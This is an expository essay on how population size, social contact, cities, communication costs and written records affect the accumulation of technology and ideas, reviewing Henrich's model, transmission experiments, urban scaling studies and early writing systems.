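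Henrich and several co-authors instead blame the population figures. N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than the number in a named group. In the North American data, Collard counted nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although the Shoshone intermarried and held rituals together. Baskets, bows and other technologies spread widely across the region, and so did shell money. Comparing these groups is therefore a little like asking whether large American cities use more kinds of tools than small ones. The population counts are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared Collard's source with an older review of the census evidence for fifteen Californian groups, and the two agreed on only one. For the North Foothill Yokuts, Collard's source gives 360 people and the review gives 3,900.

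Collard and his co-authors had already rejected the argument about contact, because they found an effect of population among farmers using the same kind of raw estimate. But the farming sample included islands and whole peoples with their own languages, so its population figures are probably closer to the number of people who shared techniques. Errors in the hunter-gatherer figures would hide a real effect of population without creating the link between risk and toolkits. The studies are therefore good evidence that danger and climate shape toolkits, but weak evidence that population does not.

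By 2016 the two sides disagreed about how many studies supported the population explanation. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against at least one other cause, and counted two in favour and six against. Henrich's side replied that several of the six reused much the same data and that one contained no test. They also listed eight omitted studies, including evidence that the languages of larger Polynesian populations gain new words faster and lose old ones more slowly. Better measurement may matter more than another count of studies. *The archaeology of climate change* (2025) finds that researchers on cumulative culture still tend to focus on how people learn and innovate and neglect measuring changes in the artefacts.

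### Experiments with small groups

In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues put players of a computer game into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make a simple tool and a more complex one that earned more. The small groups were much more likely to give up the complex tool and lose the ability to make it.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran chains of ten generations in which each learner could study the work of either one or five people from the previous generation. In one experiment, learners used unfamiliar software to reproduce an image. By the tenth generation, the least skilled learner with five people to learn from did better than the most skilled learner with only one. In a second experiment, learners passed on a set of climbing knots that an expert had taught the first generation. Skill fell in both groups, but it fell less when learners had five people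 to learn from.

The exceptions involve paper planes. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) let people see the planes of one, two or three predecessors and found no advantage in seeing more. Henrich and colleagues think the task was too easy for numbers to matter. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* that flight distance improved over the generations when each person had one model to learn from, but not when they had two or four. Participants with more models had access to better planes but didn't copy them selectively, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind. Yet people with one model improved only about as much as people working alone, so the skill hardly needs cultural transmission. Martens, a critic of the study, suggested that the larger groups would have done better if participants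 had known whom to copy, for example by knowing each maker's prestige. Fay and colleagues call this plausible but untested in their *Reply to Martens*.

Small groups can partly stand in for large ones in the experiments, because only the ratio between group sizes enters Henrich's equation. Going from five models to one should reduce skill by 1.6β per generation, as much as going from 4,000 learners to 800. In the model, though, a large population maintains a hard skill through attempts that succeed perhaps once in a thousand times, and sixteen players will produce few of those. The experiments show that people who can choose among a few demonstrations often do better than people who see only one, but they can't show that people find and copy the one exceptional craftsman among hundreds. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) raises a related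 doubt about towns and cities, where people may face too many similar options to pick out the best.

### Whom do people copy?

The main theoretical dispute between Vaesen's and Henrich's groups is over the assumption that learners copy the best. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small societies in which people mostly learned from their parents. If everyone copies a parent, a gifted net-maker's improvements reach only her own children, and the group's simulations of this case show no link between population size and skill. Krist Vaesen's earlier simulations, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), showed no link when people copied whatever was most common, and a link only over a certain range of population sizes when people copied at random.

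Henrich's original paper also covers the case where a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. The whole change in skill is then multiplied by p, so progress and decay both slow down but the critical group size stays the same. This assumes that learners who copy their parents lose no skill on average, which is optimistic. Even without that assumption, the critical size need not rise much. If only half the learners copy the expert, doubling the population restores the number who would copy the expert if everyone did. The theory fails only if almost nobody learns from skilled people other than their parents.

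The evidence suggests that some people learn skills from others besides their parents. Henrich and colleagues argue that children first learn from their parents and later switch to someone else if that person is clearly better. The Aka, foragers of central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents. But Aka boys also learned from great elephant hunters, and the Aka had recently adopted the crossbow, a skill that could not have been passed down through generations of parents. In the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos did not match those of their parents, even though people there tend to say their parents taught them.

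Vaesen's group also questions whether a loss of skill leads people to abandon a tool. Suppose an epidemic kills the best net-makers and the catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90. The survivors might keep using nets, because they have fewer people to feed, or practise until they recover the skill. Henrich's side replies that tools can fail all at once. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless rather than 10% worse, and nobody has a reason to learn how to make arrows. Both patterns surely occur, so the model fits best where a tool depends on several difficult steps. Vaesen's group answered in *Reply to Henrich et al*, whose subtitle calls the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

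Teaching also affects which skills a group keeps. Madsen and Lipo (2014), in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, simulated skills that people must learn in order, as a child learns multiplication before long division. Populations built up richer sets of skills when experts were more likely to teach a learner the missing step. Madsen and Lipo suspect that population size is a secondary influence and that other factors often outweigh it. Henrich's equation shows how this could happen. Teaching that lowers α/β from 8 to 7 helps a skill as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7, and written instructions may do the same.

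### A threshold in Colombia?

If difficult technologies need a minimum population, several of them might appear soon after a region passes that minimum. Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, looked for this pattern in Colombia, using the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a sign of human activity. They estimate that activity began to grow about thirteen times faster around 3,600 years ago. The earliest dated goldwork is about 3,500 years old, and the earliest raised fields, built by farmers on land that flooded, are about 3,300 years old. People had been managing plants for over 11,000 years and making pottery for almost 7,000.

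Fajardo and colleagues infer that communities innovated when enough people were exchanging ideas and conditions were stable, rather than when hardship forced them to. The dates are compatible with this but can't establish it. The change in growth could have come at any time between about 3,800 and 3,300 years ago, so nobody can tell whether it preceded the goldwork. Metalworking may also have spread from the Andes to the south, where people were hammering gold several centuries earlier. Busier periods also leave more remains, so the oldest surviving example of a technology is more likely to come from one of them. Pottery and managed plants show that people could develop and keep important techniques long before the supposed threshold.

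### Why the logarithm matters

In Henrich's model, technology can stop improving or decline even if human intelligence stays the same. A small, isolated group may produce inventive people in every generation and still lose their inventions, because too few learners can reproduce them. This could help explain why technology improved so slowly when most people lived in small groups, although there is less evidence of actual losses than the theory's popularity suggests.

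The model is much less useful for explaining why progress later accelerated. Its equation can also be written as:

change in average skill = β ln(N/N*)

Skill improves by 2.3β per generation in a group with ten times the critical number of learners, and by 4.6β in a group with a hundred times the critical number. The second group has ten times as many people as the first but progresses only twice as fast, whereas in Kremer's model it would progress ten times as fast. In the idea equation, λ therefore falls as a group grows, from above 1 just over the threshold to 0.43 at ten times the threshold and 0.14 at a thousand times.

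Gains also grow more slowly than group size when nobody makes copying errors. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, simulated groups of one, two, four and eight agents that built electronic circuits from one another's earlier designs. All twenty groups of eight completed the set of target circuits within 100,000 rounds, while none of the lone agents did. But improvements to existing circuits rose roughly with the square root of group size, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

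Whether growth is hyperbolic depends on whether skill rises with the logarithm of population N or with a power of it. Suppose that each unit of skill raises technology by a fixed percentage and that population follows technology, as in Kremer's model. If the growth rate is proportional to ln(N/N*), it doubles at regular intervals, whereas if it were proportional to N, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. With the logarithm, growth still accelerates, but population remains finite at every date.

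## Contact between minds: networks, density and cities

The dispute over the Shoshone toolkits was ultimately about how many people were learning from one another. Population size, population density and the number of people each person exchanges ideas with are easy to confuse. Ideas pass only between people in contact, so two populations of equal size may progress at very different speeds.

### Size, density and contact

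Suppose a hundred people live on 100 square kilometres. Population and density are the same in every row of this table, but the amount of contact between people varies.

| Arrangement | Pairs in contact | Direct contacts per person | People whose ideas can eventually reach you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten camps of ten, no visits between camps | 450 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten camps of ten, one friendship between each pair of camps | 495 | 9.9 on average | 99 |
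| One village where everyone talks to everyone | 4,950 | 99 | 99 |

The 45 friendships in the second row raise the number of pairs by only a tenth, but they let an idea travel from anyone to anyone else in at most three steps. Density can also halve without changing the network, if the camps spread out over 200 square kilometres and people walk farther to see the same friends.

Real foragers roughly match the second row. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues interviewed Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania about their dealings with adults in other bands. The chance that two randomly chosen adults of the same sex had interacted in a given way within a year was between 5% and 29%, and shared rituals raised it more than kinship did. Even at 5%, someone with 400 adults of the same sex in the wider population would interact with 20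 of them a year.

In the idea equation, easier communication raises g if the population stays the same, while λ rises if each person's contacts grow with population. When each person talks to a fixed number of others, doubling the population doubles the number of conversations, which suggests a λ of about 1. If everyone talked to everyone, doubling the population would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, and λ could approach 2. People in a large society don't have time to talk to everyone, so λ depends on how quickly each person's circle of contacts grows as the population does.

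### Density and the timing of Stone Age inventions

People at Blombos Cave in South Africa made abstract art and shell ornaments about 75,000 years ago. *Expanding the causal menu* recounts that archaeologists long believed complex tools, ornaments and art appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Art and ornaments like those at Blombos later disappeared from the African record and returned for good only from about 40,000 years ago. A late genetic change in the brain would not explain this early start and long gap.

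Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, offered an explanation that doesn't require a change in intelligence. They extended Henrich's model from one group to many groups on a map. In each generation, children learned a skill from a parent and could then improve it by copying another adult, most likely a skilled one. Some people also moved between groups. After 100 generations, the researchers checked whether average skill had risen or fallen.

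Once the map held more than about 50 groups, adding more barely raised people's skill, but packing the groups closer together did raise it. When one half of the map had ten times the density of the other, its people became more skilled, even though migrants could cross the border. People in one half also became more skilled when density was equal but they moved ten times as far. Newcomers bring skill levels that a group lacks, which gives learners better people to copy. A group with many newcomers can therefore keep a skill that an isolated group would have to be much larger to keep, and the benefit is greatest for the hardest skills.

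In Kremer's model every extra person adds to technological progress, but in this simulation people in distant groups add almost nothing once there are enough groups nearby. However, the simulation follows only one skill, so it leaves out anything else those distant people might invent.

To test the idea, Powell and colleagues took ancient population sizes from a reconstruction based on mitochondrial DNA. They treated Europe's population density 45,000 years ago as the threshold for complex behaviour and calculated when other regions reached it.

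| Region | Reached Europe's density (years ago) | Archaeological evidence (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 101,000 | 90,000–70,000, then a gap |
| Middle East and North Africa | about 40,000 | about 45,000 in western Asia |
| Southern Asia | about 52,000 | about 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | about 40,000 | about 22,000 |

The first two rows fit fairly well, and the last two are off by about 20,000 years. Powell and colleagues suggest that the method overestimated early Asian populations, or that groups there had too little contact with one another. The DNA also shows no fall in African population during the gap, though they point out that the method could miss one and that the climate worsened at about that time. The threshold is also very uncertain. Their estimate for Europe is 2,905 people, with a plausible range of 280 to 15,934, using a genetic measure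 that gives figures well below the number of people actually alive.

Vaesen and colleagues object that skill in the model should improve whenever population grows, not only when it reaches some critical density. They compared the archaeological dates with the dates when growth began and found mismatches in sub-Saharan Africa, Australia and both parts of Asia. This objection is only partly fair, because each skill in the model does have its own threshold. But beads, bone points and rock art take skills of differing difficulty, so there is no reason to expect them all to appear at once.

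Their other, more damaging objection is that a newer reconstruction, based on many genes instead of one stretch of DNA, shows the African population shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, just when the new behaviour appeared. It also puts Europe's population at a historic low when the transition took place there. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* adds that the simulation fails under more cautious assumptions about how skills vary and how well people choose whom to copy, while Henrich's original model largely holds up. The simulation shows how contact could make up for small numbers, but it matches the dates too loosely to be evidence that this happened.

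### Groups that do better with less contact

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed an experiment in which more contact could do harm as well as spread good techniques. They put 144 students into groups of six and asked each student to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients in threes. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations yielded a new ingredient, and each opened a separate path of further improvements. After the third step on either path, players could advance only by combining the third ingredient from one path with the third from the other.

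In half of the 24 groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of 72 trials. The other groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

The fully connected groups led at first but reached their best remedies after only 35 trials on average. Half of them completed one path and a third completed the other, but none completed both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups completed both paths and then combined them. If the level of contact had made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would be in partly connected groups would have been about 1 in 440.

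More communication reduced variety because players copied success. They adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery almost 70% of the time. Suppose one treatment cures 60 patients in a hundred and another cures 50, but a combination of improved versions would cure 90. If everyone sees both results, they will all sensibly work on the first treatment, so nobody improves the second and the combination never appears. People who have not heard of the first treatment keep working on the second. Any group that shares everything at once, including a team of AI agents, could lose variety in the same way.

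Separation does not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path, about as often as coin flips would produce. In the other two, the pairs had taken different paths but converged after contact revealed which was ahead.

The benefit also depends on the kind of problem. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2012 that better-connected groups did better at searching a map for its most rewarding point. Their players could jump to any point, so a group stuck in a poor area could leave in one move. In Derex and Boyd's game, players could reach later inventions only through earlier ones, which is closer to how technology develops. But copying an ingredient in that game took only a few clicks, and nobody forgot how to make one. Where skills are hard to learn, small separate groups would lose some of them, as Henrich's model implies,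 and the benefit would shrink or disappear.

Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated a similar game on real social networks. For a month, Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines wore wristbands that recorded who came within three metres of whom. Among 53 adults in seven forest camps, the sensors recorded 35% of the 1,378 possible pairs at least once. Among 37 adults in three coastal camps, they recorded 69% of possible pairs.

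In the simulation, people in the forest network needed an average of 510 rounds to find the final medicine when every discovery reached everyone at once. They needed 177 when discoverers told only their real-life contacts, and 61 when they told only the close relatives among those contacts. The corresponding figures for the coastal network were 699, 517 and 99. Pairs from different camps often made the last step, because each camp had maintained a different line of medicines.

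These numbers depend on generous assumptions. Listeners learned every discovery instantly and perfectly, so keeping knowledge within the family carried no risk of losing it. The simulation, like the experiment, also required players to join two separate paths. But real knowledge does seem to be spread out this way. The BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but nobody researchers interviewed knew all of them.

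The best arrangement probably lies between isolation and complete contact. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) found that intermediate levels of fragmentation maximize cultural accumulation. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, this is because too many links reduce the variety of solutions, and too few prevent people from combining them. Separation helps only when groups invent faster than inventions spread between them. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, populations changed abruptly at about five contacts per person. Below that number they kept many skills at a low standard, and above it they had fewer skills but performed them much better.

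*Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a model in which a migrant sets off a burst of invention because the newcomer's knowledge can combine with everything the hosts already know. If migrants are very rare, however, the population slowly loses these gains and returns to its earlier repertoire. Contact could therefore explain some sudden advances in prehistory without any change in population size, though archaeologists can seldom tell how often groups met.

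### Do big cities invent more?

Modern cities offer far better records. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared hundreds of urban areas and found that many quantities follow a simple rule:

Y = Y₀·N^β

N is a city's population, Y is the quantity being measured, such as patents, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, Y grows in proportion to population.

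| Quantity | β | Effect of doubling the city's population |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many |
| Inventors (US) | 1.25 | 2.38 times as many |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | 2.17 times as much |
| Housing (US) | 1.00 | twice as much |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much |

A city with twice the people therefore has about 21% more patents per person. Most of this difference comes from large cities having a larger share of inventors. In a city ten times as large, each inventor produces only about 5% more patents. The exponent of 1.27 would support Kuznets's view of cities if it were an estimate of λ, but we cannot tell from it whether city life turned people into inventors or cities attracted people who already were.

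Bettencourt and colleagues also derived an equation for how a city grows. They assumed that it uses its resources, Y₀·N^β, either to maintain its residents, at a cost of R each per year, or to add new ones, at a cost of E each:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, (Y₀/E)·N^(β−1) − R/E. If β is below 1, the first term shrinks as the city grows, and growth stops when the two terms are equal. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to grow, growth is hyperbolic, and N reaches infinity at a finite date. When maintenance takes few resources, β − 1 corresponds to B in Roodman's rule.

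Bettencourt and colleagues argue that, because no city has infinite resources, growth must end in stagnation and collapse before that date unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. The time available in each cycle is roughly proportional to N^(1−β), so a larger city needs its next innovation sooner. They put this time at a few decades for a large city, and fitted successive bursts of growth in New York with a β of 1.09. At that value, a city ten times larger has only 19% less time, so the time between innovations shortens quite slowly as a city grows.

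A larger gap in the argument is that the growth equation does not explain where innovations come from. It gives a date by which a city needs an innovation, but no reason to expect one by then. The equation is also applied to a single city over many years, although its exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time. And cities can grow through migration, but the world as a whole cannot.

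Later researchers questioned these exponents. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using different thresholds for density and commuting. Most quantities grew in proportion to population wherever the boundaries lay. For the rest, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. These results make a single universal exponent for invention hard to defend.

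Population may also be the wrong measure of contact. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) cites an argument by Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga that neither size nor density is adequate. Density is inadequate because a tiny, crowded cluster offers few people to meet, and size is inadequate because someone at the edge of a huge city cannot easily reach most of its residents.

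Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias found that in 2020, American cities with twice the population had average wages about 4% higher. They warn that this comparison cannot show that proximity caused the difference. Productive people may move to large cities, and a good harbour may make a city both large and rich. Chance can also create the pattern, for example when a few people produce most of the output, because a large city is more likely to contain one of them.

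### Cheap letters, boycotts and closed bars

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying events that changed how easily people communicated without changing where they lived. Before 1840, postage in Britain depended on how far a letter travelled. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, which was 10–20% of a professor's daily wage. In January 1840 the government introduced a uniform rate of one penny for a light letter, and the price of the Edinburgh letter fell to two pence. Within a year, the number of letters rose from 73 million to 151 million.

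Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, used differences in the saving on postage from one pair of places to another. For 1830 to 1849, they located the people who wrote for the *Philosophical Transactions*, Britain's leading scientific journal, and the scientists they cited. They reconstructed the old postage between them from a map of post roads and 618 post offices. Because the old charges rose in steps with distance, pairs of scientists at similar distances could save different amounts.

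Citations rose most between scientists whose postage had fallen most. The postal reform removed about 70% of the decline in citations caused by the higher cost of communicating over longer distances, though this figure doesn't measure how much science sped up. Towns that gained the most from cheap letters also later produced more patents, even after controlling for population and access to railways, roads and waterways. Comparisons between towns can't rule out that some gained at the expense of others. Still, the evidence that cheaper communication changed whose work people used is much stronger here than in any comparison of cities.

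American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Strengthening State Capacity* covers more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905, when the government was gradually replacing political appointments in post offices with merit-based ones. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and handled more mail per worker, and joint patenting increased. Cities with reformed offices were about 50% more likely to have filed any joint patents, according to Quartz's *What a 19th century post office reform teaches us about urban innovation*.

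The First World War cut scientists off from one another, and afterwards scientists from the Allied countries boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had depended on leading research from abroad with those who had depended on leading research at home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals than the second, did less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the best 1% of research as for those who had relied on the best 3%, so it matters which people lose contact as well as how many.

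Informal contact matters too. In *Bar Talk*, Michael Andrews studied American states that banned alcohol, closing the saloons where many men met after work. Some counties in those states were already dry, so the bans changed little there. Compared with these counties, those that lost their saloons produced 8–18% fewer patents a year. The drop was smaller among women, who seldom went to saloons, so it is less likely that some other change in the counties that lost their saloons caused it.

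The closures lowered the rate of invention most in the first three years, and the effect faded as people found other places to meet. But they met different people there and went on to patent in different fields, a change that lasted longer than the drop in invention.

### Working at a distance

Letters carried ideas over distance, but inventors in the same town could still talk face to face. Computer networks have since let people work together without meeting. Bitnet, an early network, linked universities before the internet. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb found in 2008 that Bitnet increased collaboration between engineers at the universities it connected.

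Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They found that teams whose members worked in different places were consistently less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Members of the remote teams collaborated more on technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less on conceiving the research. However, teams do not form at random, and the kind of project people choose may affect whether they work remotely, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

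Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022) avoided this problem in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* by randomly assigning pairs to work in the same room or by video. Each pair was asked to think of new uses for a product. Pairs in the same room had about 17 ideas on average, and pairs on video about 15. A second experiment, with engineers in five countries, gave a similar result. Brucks and Levav attribute the difference to the way looking at a screen narrows people's attention. Pairs on video were no worse at choosing which of their ideas to pursue.

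## Writing and other lasting records

Letters and video calls connect people who are alive at the same time. Recorded memory also lets people learn from the dead.

Christopher Woods points out in *Visible Language* (2010), an Oriental Institute exhibition catalogue, that writing stores far more than human memory can, and that it lasts and travels, while speech fades at once and reaches only people nearby.

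Writing also preserves details more accurately than word of mouth. When people pass on a story orally, each teller works from the last teller's version. If every retelling keeps 95% of the details, only about half remain after 14 retellings. Readers of a text can go back to the original. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, mention an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent a letter home instead of relying on messengers, so that the Athenians would know exactly what he thought.

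### A model of forgetting

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what better memory can do. Suppose that people have 10 new ideas in each generation and forget a share δ of the ideas they already have. If A is the number of ideas, then:

change in A per generation = 10 − δ·A

Growth stops when people forget 10 ideas per generation, which happens at A = 10/δ. The stock settles at 100 ideas if they forget a tenth of them each generation, and at 1,000 if they forget a hundredth. Better records allow ten times as much technology. They also make growth last longer, though it still stops. A society that starts with nothing takes 69 generations, instead of 7, to get halfway to its limit.

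Now suppose that every 100 existing ideas lead to five new ones per generation. The change in A is then (0.05 − δ)·A.

| Share forgotten per generation | Final stock if 10 new ideas arrive per generation | Growth per generation if ideas breed ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | −5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | +4% |
| none | no limit, but only 10 more each generation | +5% |

Less forgetting turns a decline in the number of ideas into growth, but growth at a steady 4% is only exponential, because the rate itself doesn't rise. Better memory can't keep raising that rate, since forgetting can't fall below zero. For growth to keep accelerating, the rate at which existing ideas lead to new ones must keep rising.

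Adding forgetting to Kremer's simple model would lower the growth rate of technology from g·P to g·P − δ, where P is the population, g is each person's contribution to growth and δ is the rate of forgetting. Technology would then decline if P is below δ/g and grow if P is above it. Cutting δ to a tenth also cuts this threshold to a tenth. By reducing forgetting, records could therefore start the loop between population and invention in a society that was previously too small for it, although the acceleration afterwards would come from the growing population.

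### Thinking with records

Records may also help people have new ideas. The psychologist Merlin Donald argued in *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991) that human thought changed when people began to use what he called external symbolic storage, meaning symbols kept outside the brain, from pictures to computer files. People can lay written ideas side by side, rearrange them and come back to them later. For example, many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, but few can do it in their heads. In the idea equation, this would raise g without changing the brain people are born with. The anthropologist Jack Goody also argued that writing helped develop logical inquiry, though other scholars have criticized this claim.

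A single improvement of this kind raises the growth rate once. To keep growth accelerating, people would need a series of better and better media. *The Rapid Evolution of Knowledge*, an essay that draws on Donald's book, attempts to chart such a series. It estimates that an idea took a thousand years to spread around the world with spoken language, a decade with writing in 500 BC, a year with printing in 1700 and eight hours with the internet in 2000.

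When the logarithm of the delay is plotted against the logarithm of the time before the present, these points lie close to a straight line. The essay calls this pattern doubly exponential, but a straight line on those axes is a power law, like von Foerster's population formula. This power law implies that soon after 2000 ideas would spread instantly. The figures are also guesses, as the essay states. In 500 BC no idea could have crossed the world in a decade, because the Americas had no regular contact with Eurasia.

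### Writing began as bookkeeping

The earliest known writing comes from what is now southern Iraq, where people used it to keep accounts. People in the Middle East had made small clay tokens since about 8500 BC, and by about 3500 BC they were sealing groups of them inside clay balls. Robert Englund, a specialist in early cuneiform, explains that they pressed tokens into the outside of some balls before sealing the tokens inside, leaving marks that match the number signs on the earliest tablets. With these marks, accountants no longer needed the tokens.

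Around 3300 BC, record keepers began writing signs for goods, people and institutions alongside the numbers. About 6,000 texts and fragments survive in this early script. *The Origins of Writing as a Problem of Historical Epistemology* (Damerow 2006) explains that most are accounts and nearly all the rest are word lists for training scribes. The texts don't record speech, and readers had to know the context already. One sign that later meant "to eat" at first recorded only that rations were handed out.

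Such a script was of little use for explaining how to make something. According to Oracc's *Archaic Lexical Texts*, a typical account listed goods followed by a name or title, and scribes seldom needed verbs. One early word list contains many terms for metals and metal tools, but a smith couldn't have learned from it how to cast an axe. The oldest known medical prescriptions from Mesopotamia date from the end of the third millennium BC, about a thousand years after writing began. Most of the surviving Mesopotamian recipes for glass come from a library of the seventh century BC, when craftsmen in the region had already been making glass vessels for about eight or nine hundred years.

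People also invented writing in Egypt, China and Mesoamerica, apparently without copying it from Mesopotamia. The earliest surviving Chinese texts record questions to the gods, and early Maya writing commemorates events. Both peoples may also have kept accounts on bamboo or bark that later rotted. In Mesopotamia, writing appeared after cities and their administrations had grown, so the Oriental Institute catalogue treats it as a response to a more complex society rather than its cause. Farming began more than 6,000 years before writing, so writing cannot have caused it, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued.

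### Knotted cords and trained memories

The Inca ran an empire some 4,000 km long without a script. Their officials used khipus, sets of knotted strings hanging from a main cord. The knots represent decimal numbers. *Knot Just Numbers* (Medrano, 2021) describes khipus as the Inca counterpart of writing.

Khipus often contain a way to check for mistakes. In *How Can Data Science Contribute to Understanding the Khipu Code?*, Medrano and Khosla searched 650 khipus by computer and found meaningful patterns, mostly sums, in at least 74%. For example, three strings might record 20, 35 and 45, and a fourth their total, 100. If someone misread or altered one of the knots, the total would no longer match. People could also update a khipu. The conquistador Hernando Pizarro wrote in 1533 that when his men raided an Inca storehouse, the record-keepers untied some knots and tied others elsewhere.

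Researchers do not know whether khipus also recorded words. Discover's *Untangling the Ancient Inca Code of Strings* reports that the anthropologist Sabine Hyland found 95 distinct signs, made from combinations of colour, fibre and twist, on khipus from one Peruvian village. That might be enough for a writing system, but other researchers think khipus were only memory aids. Until someone deciphers more than the numbers, nobody can tell whether any khipu contains instructions for a craft.

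People can also preserve long texts in memory. Icelanders relied on a law-speaker who knew the laws by heart, and they didn't write them down until after AD 1100. In India, reciters preserved the Vedas, a large body of sacred texts, for centuries before anyone wrote them down. They learned the words in several patterns. In one, they recited the first two words forwards, backwards and forwards again, then did the same with the second and third, and so on. Dropping or swapping a word breaks the pattern, which makes the mistake easier to notice.

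Trained memory can be very accurate, but it takes years of practice, and each new text leaves the reciter less time for the old ones. It therefore suits a fixed set of hymns better than a growing stock of techniques.

### Did societies need better records to keep growing?

Large societies have more to keep track of, so poor records might limit how large they can become. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for such a limit in Seshat, a database in which researchers code features of past societies century by century. Their sample contained 285 polities in 30 regions, from villages to empires, and ran from the Neolithic, when farming began, to just before industrialization. They combined 51 variables into nine measures. Four described scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels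 of hierarchy. The others were government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

They then used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many related measures with a few combined scores. The first score accounted for 77% of the variation and rose with all nine measures, so it gauges overall complexity. The second accounted for only 6% and was higher when a society's writing, texts and money were more advanced for its size.

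Shin and colleagues averaged the second score across polities with similar first scores. As complexity increased, the average fell, then rose, then fell again. They concluded that societies first grew mainly in scale, then mainly improved how they handled information, and then grew in scale again. They called the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold. Kohler and colleagues give median populations of about 23,000 for the polities they used as examples near the first threshold and 87,000 for those near the second.

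Japan's Kansai region fits this account. It was close to the Information Threshold around AD 400. Over the next two centuries, the dominant clan greatly extended its territory, and by 600 the region was adopting Chinese script, a national treasury and a formal law code.

Kohler and Wolpert, who worked on both papers, later called the model tentative and its analysis somewhat crude. If poor records held societies back, growth should slow before a society improves its records and speed up afterwards. Nobody had tested this prediction when they wrote.

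Other historians distrust the database. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues criticized a Seshat study of religion in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*. Fewer than a third of its codes for religion and ritual in 12 Chinese polities matched codes that experts had written or checked. Research assistants had also copied observations from one period to later ones, so 110 data points for one Chinese region rested on only 16 independent observations. Currie, Feeney and colleagues replied for the Seshat team in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* that the critics had misunderstood the data.

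Most of these complaints concern the data on religion, which Shin and colleagues didn't use. But Slingerland and colleagues also say that the 2018 paper behind Shin's dataset overstated how thoroughly experts had checked it. If assistants copied codes for writing or money across centuries in the same way, they could have blurred the sequence the argument depends on. Other studies provide little independent support. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them draw on Seshat.

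The Americas are a particular problem. They supply only six of the 30 regions, and the sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. The Inca Empire gets a very low score for handling information, partly because the coding assumes that writing represents speech. The Maya had elaborate writing in fairly small states. The people of Teotihuacan, a far larger city, knew of their neighbours' scripts but made little use of them, according to *Can Government Be Self-Organized?*.

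Even if the thresholds are real, they concern the size of states rather than the pace of invention. A better tax register can help a king rule more people without helping anyone design a better plough. When a reviewer asked whether the pattern might continue through the industrial revolution, Shin and colleagues declined to speculate (Nature Communications, *Reviewers' Comments*, 2020).

### When few people could read

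For most of the time since writing began, few people could read. Early scripts in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China were hard to learn because they used large numbers of signs, many of which stood for whole words. Alphabets were easier, but the historian William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that more than nine in ten people in the Roman Empire were still illiterate.

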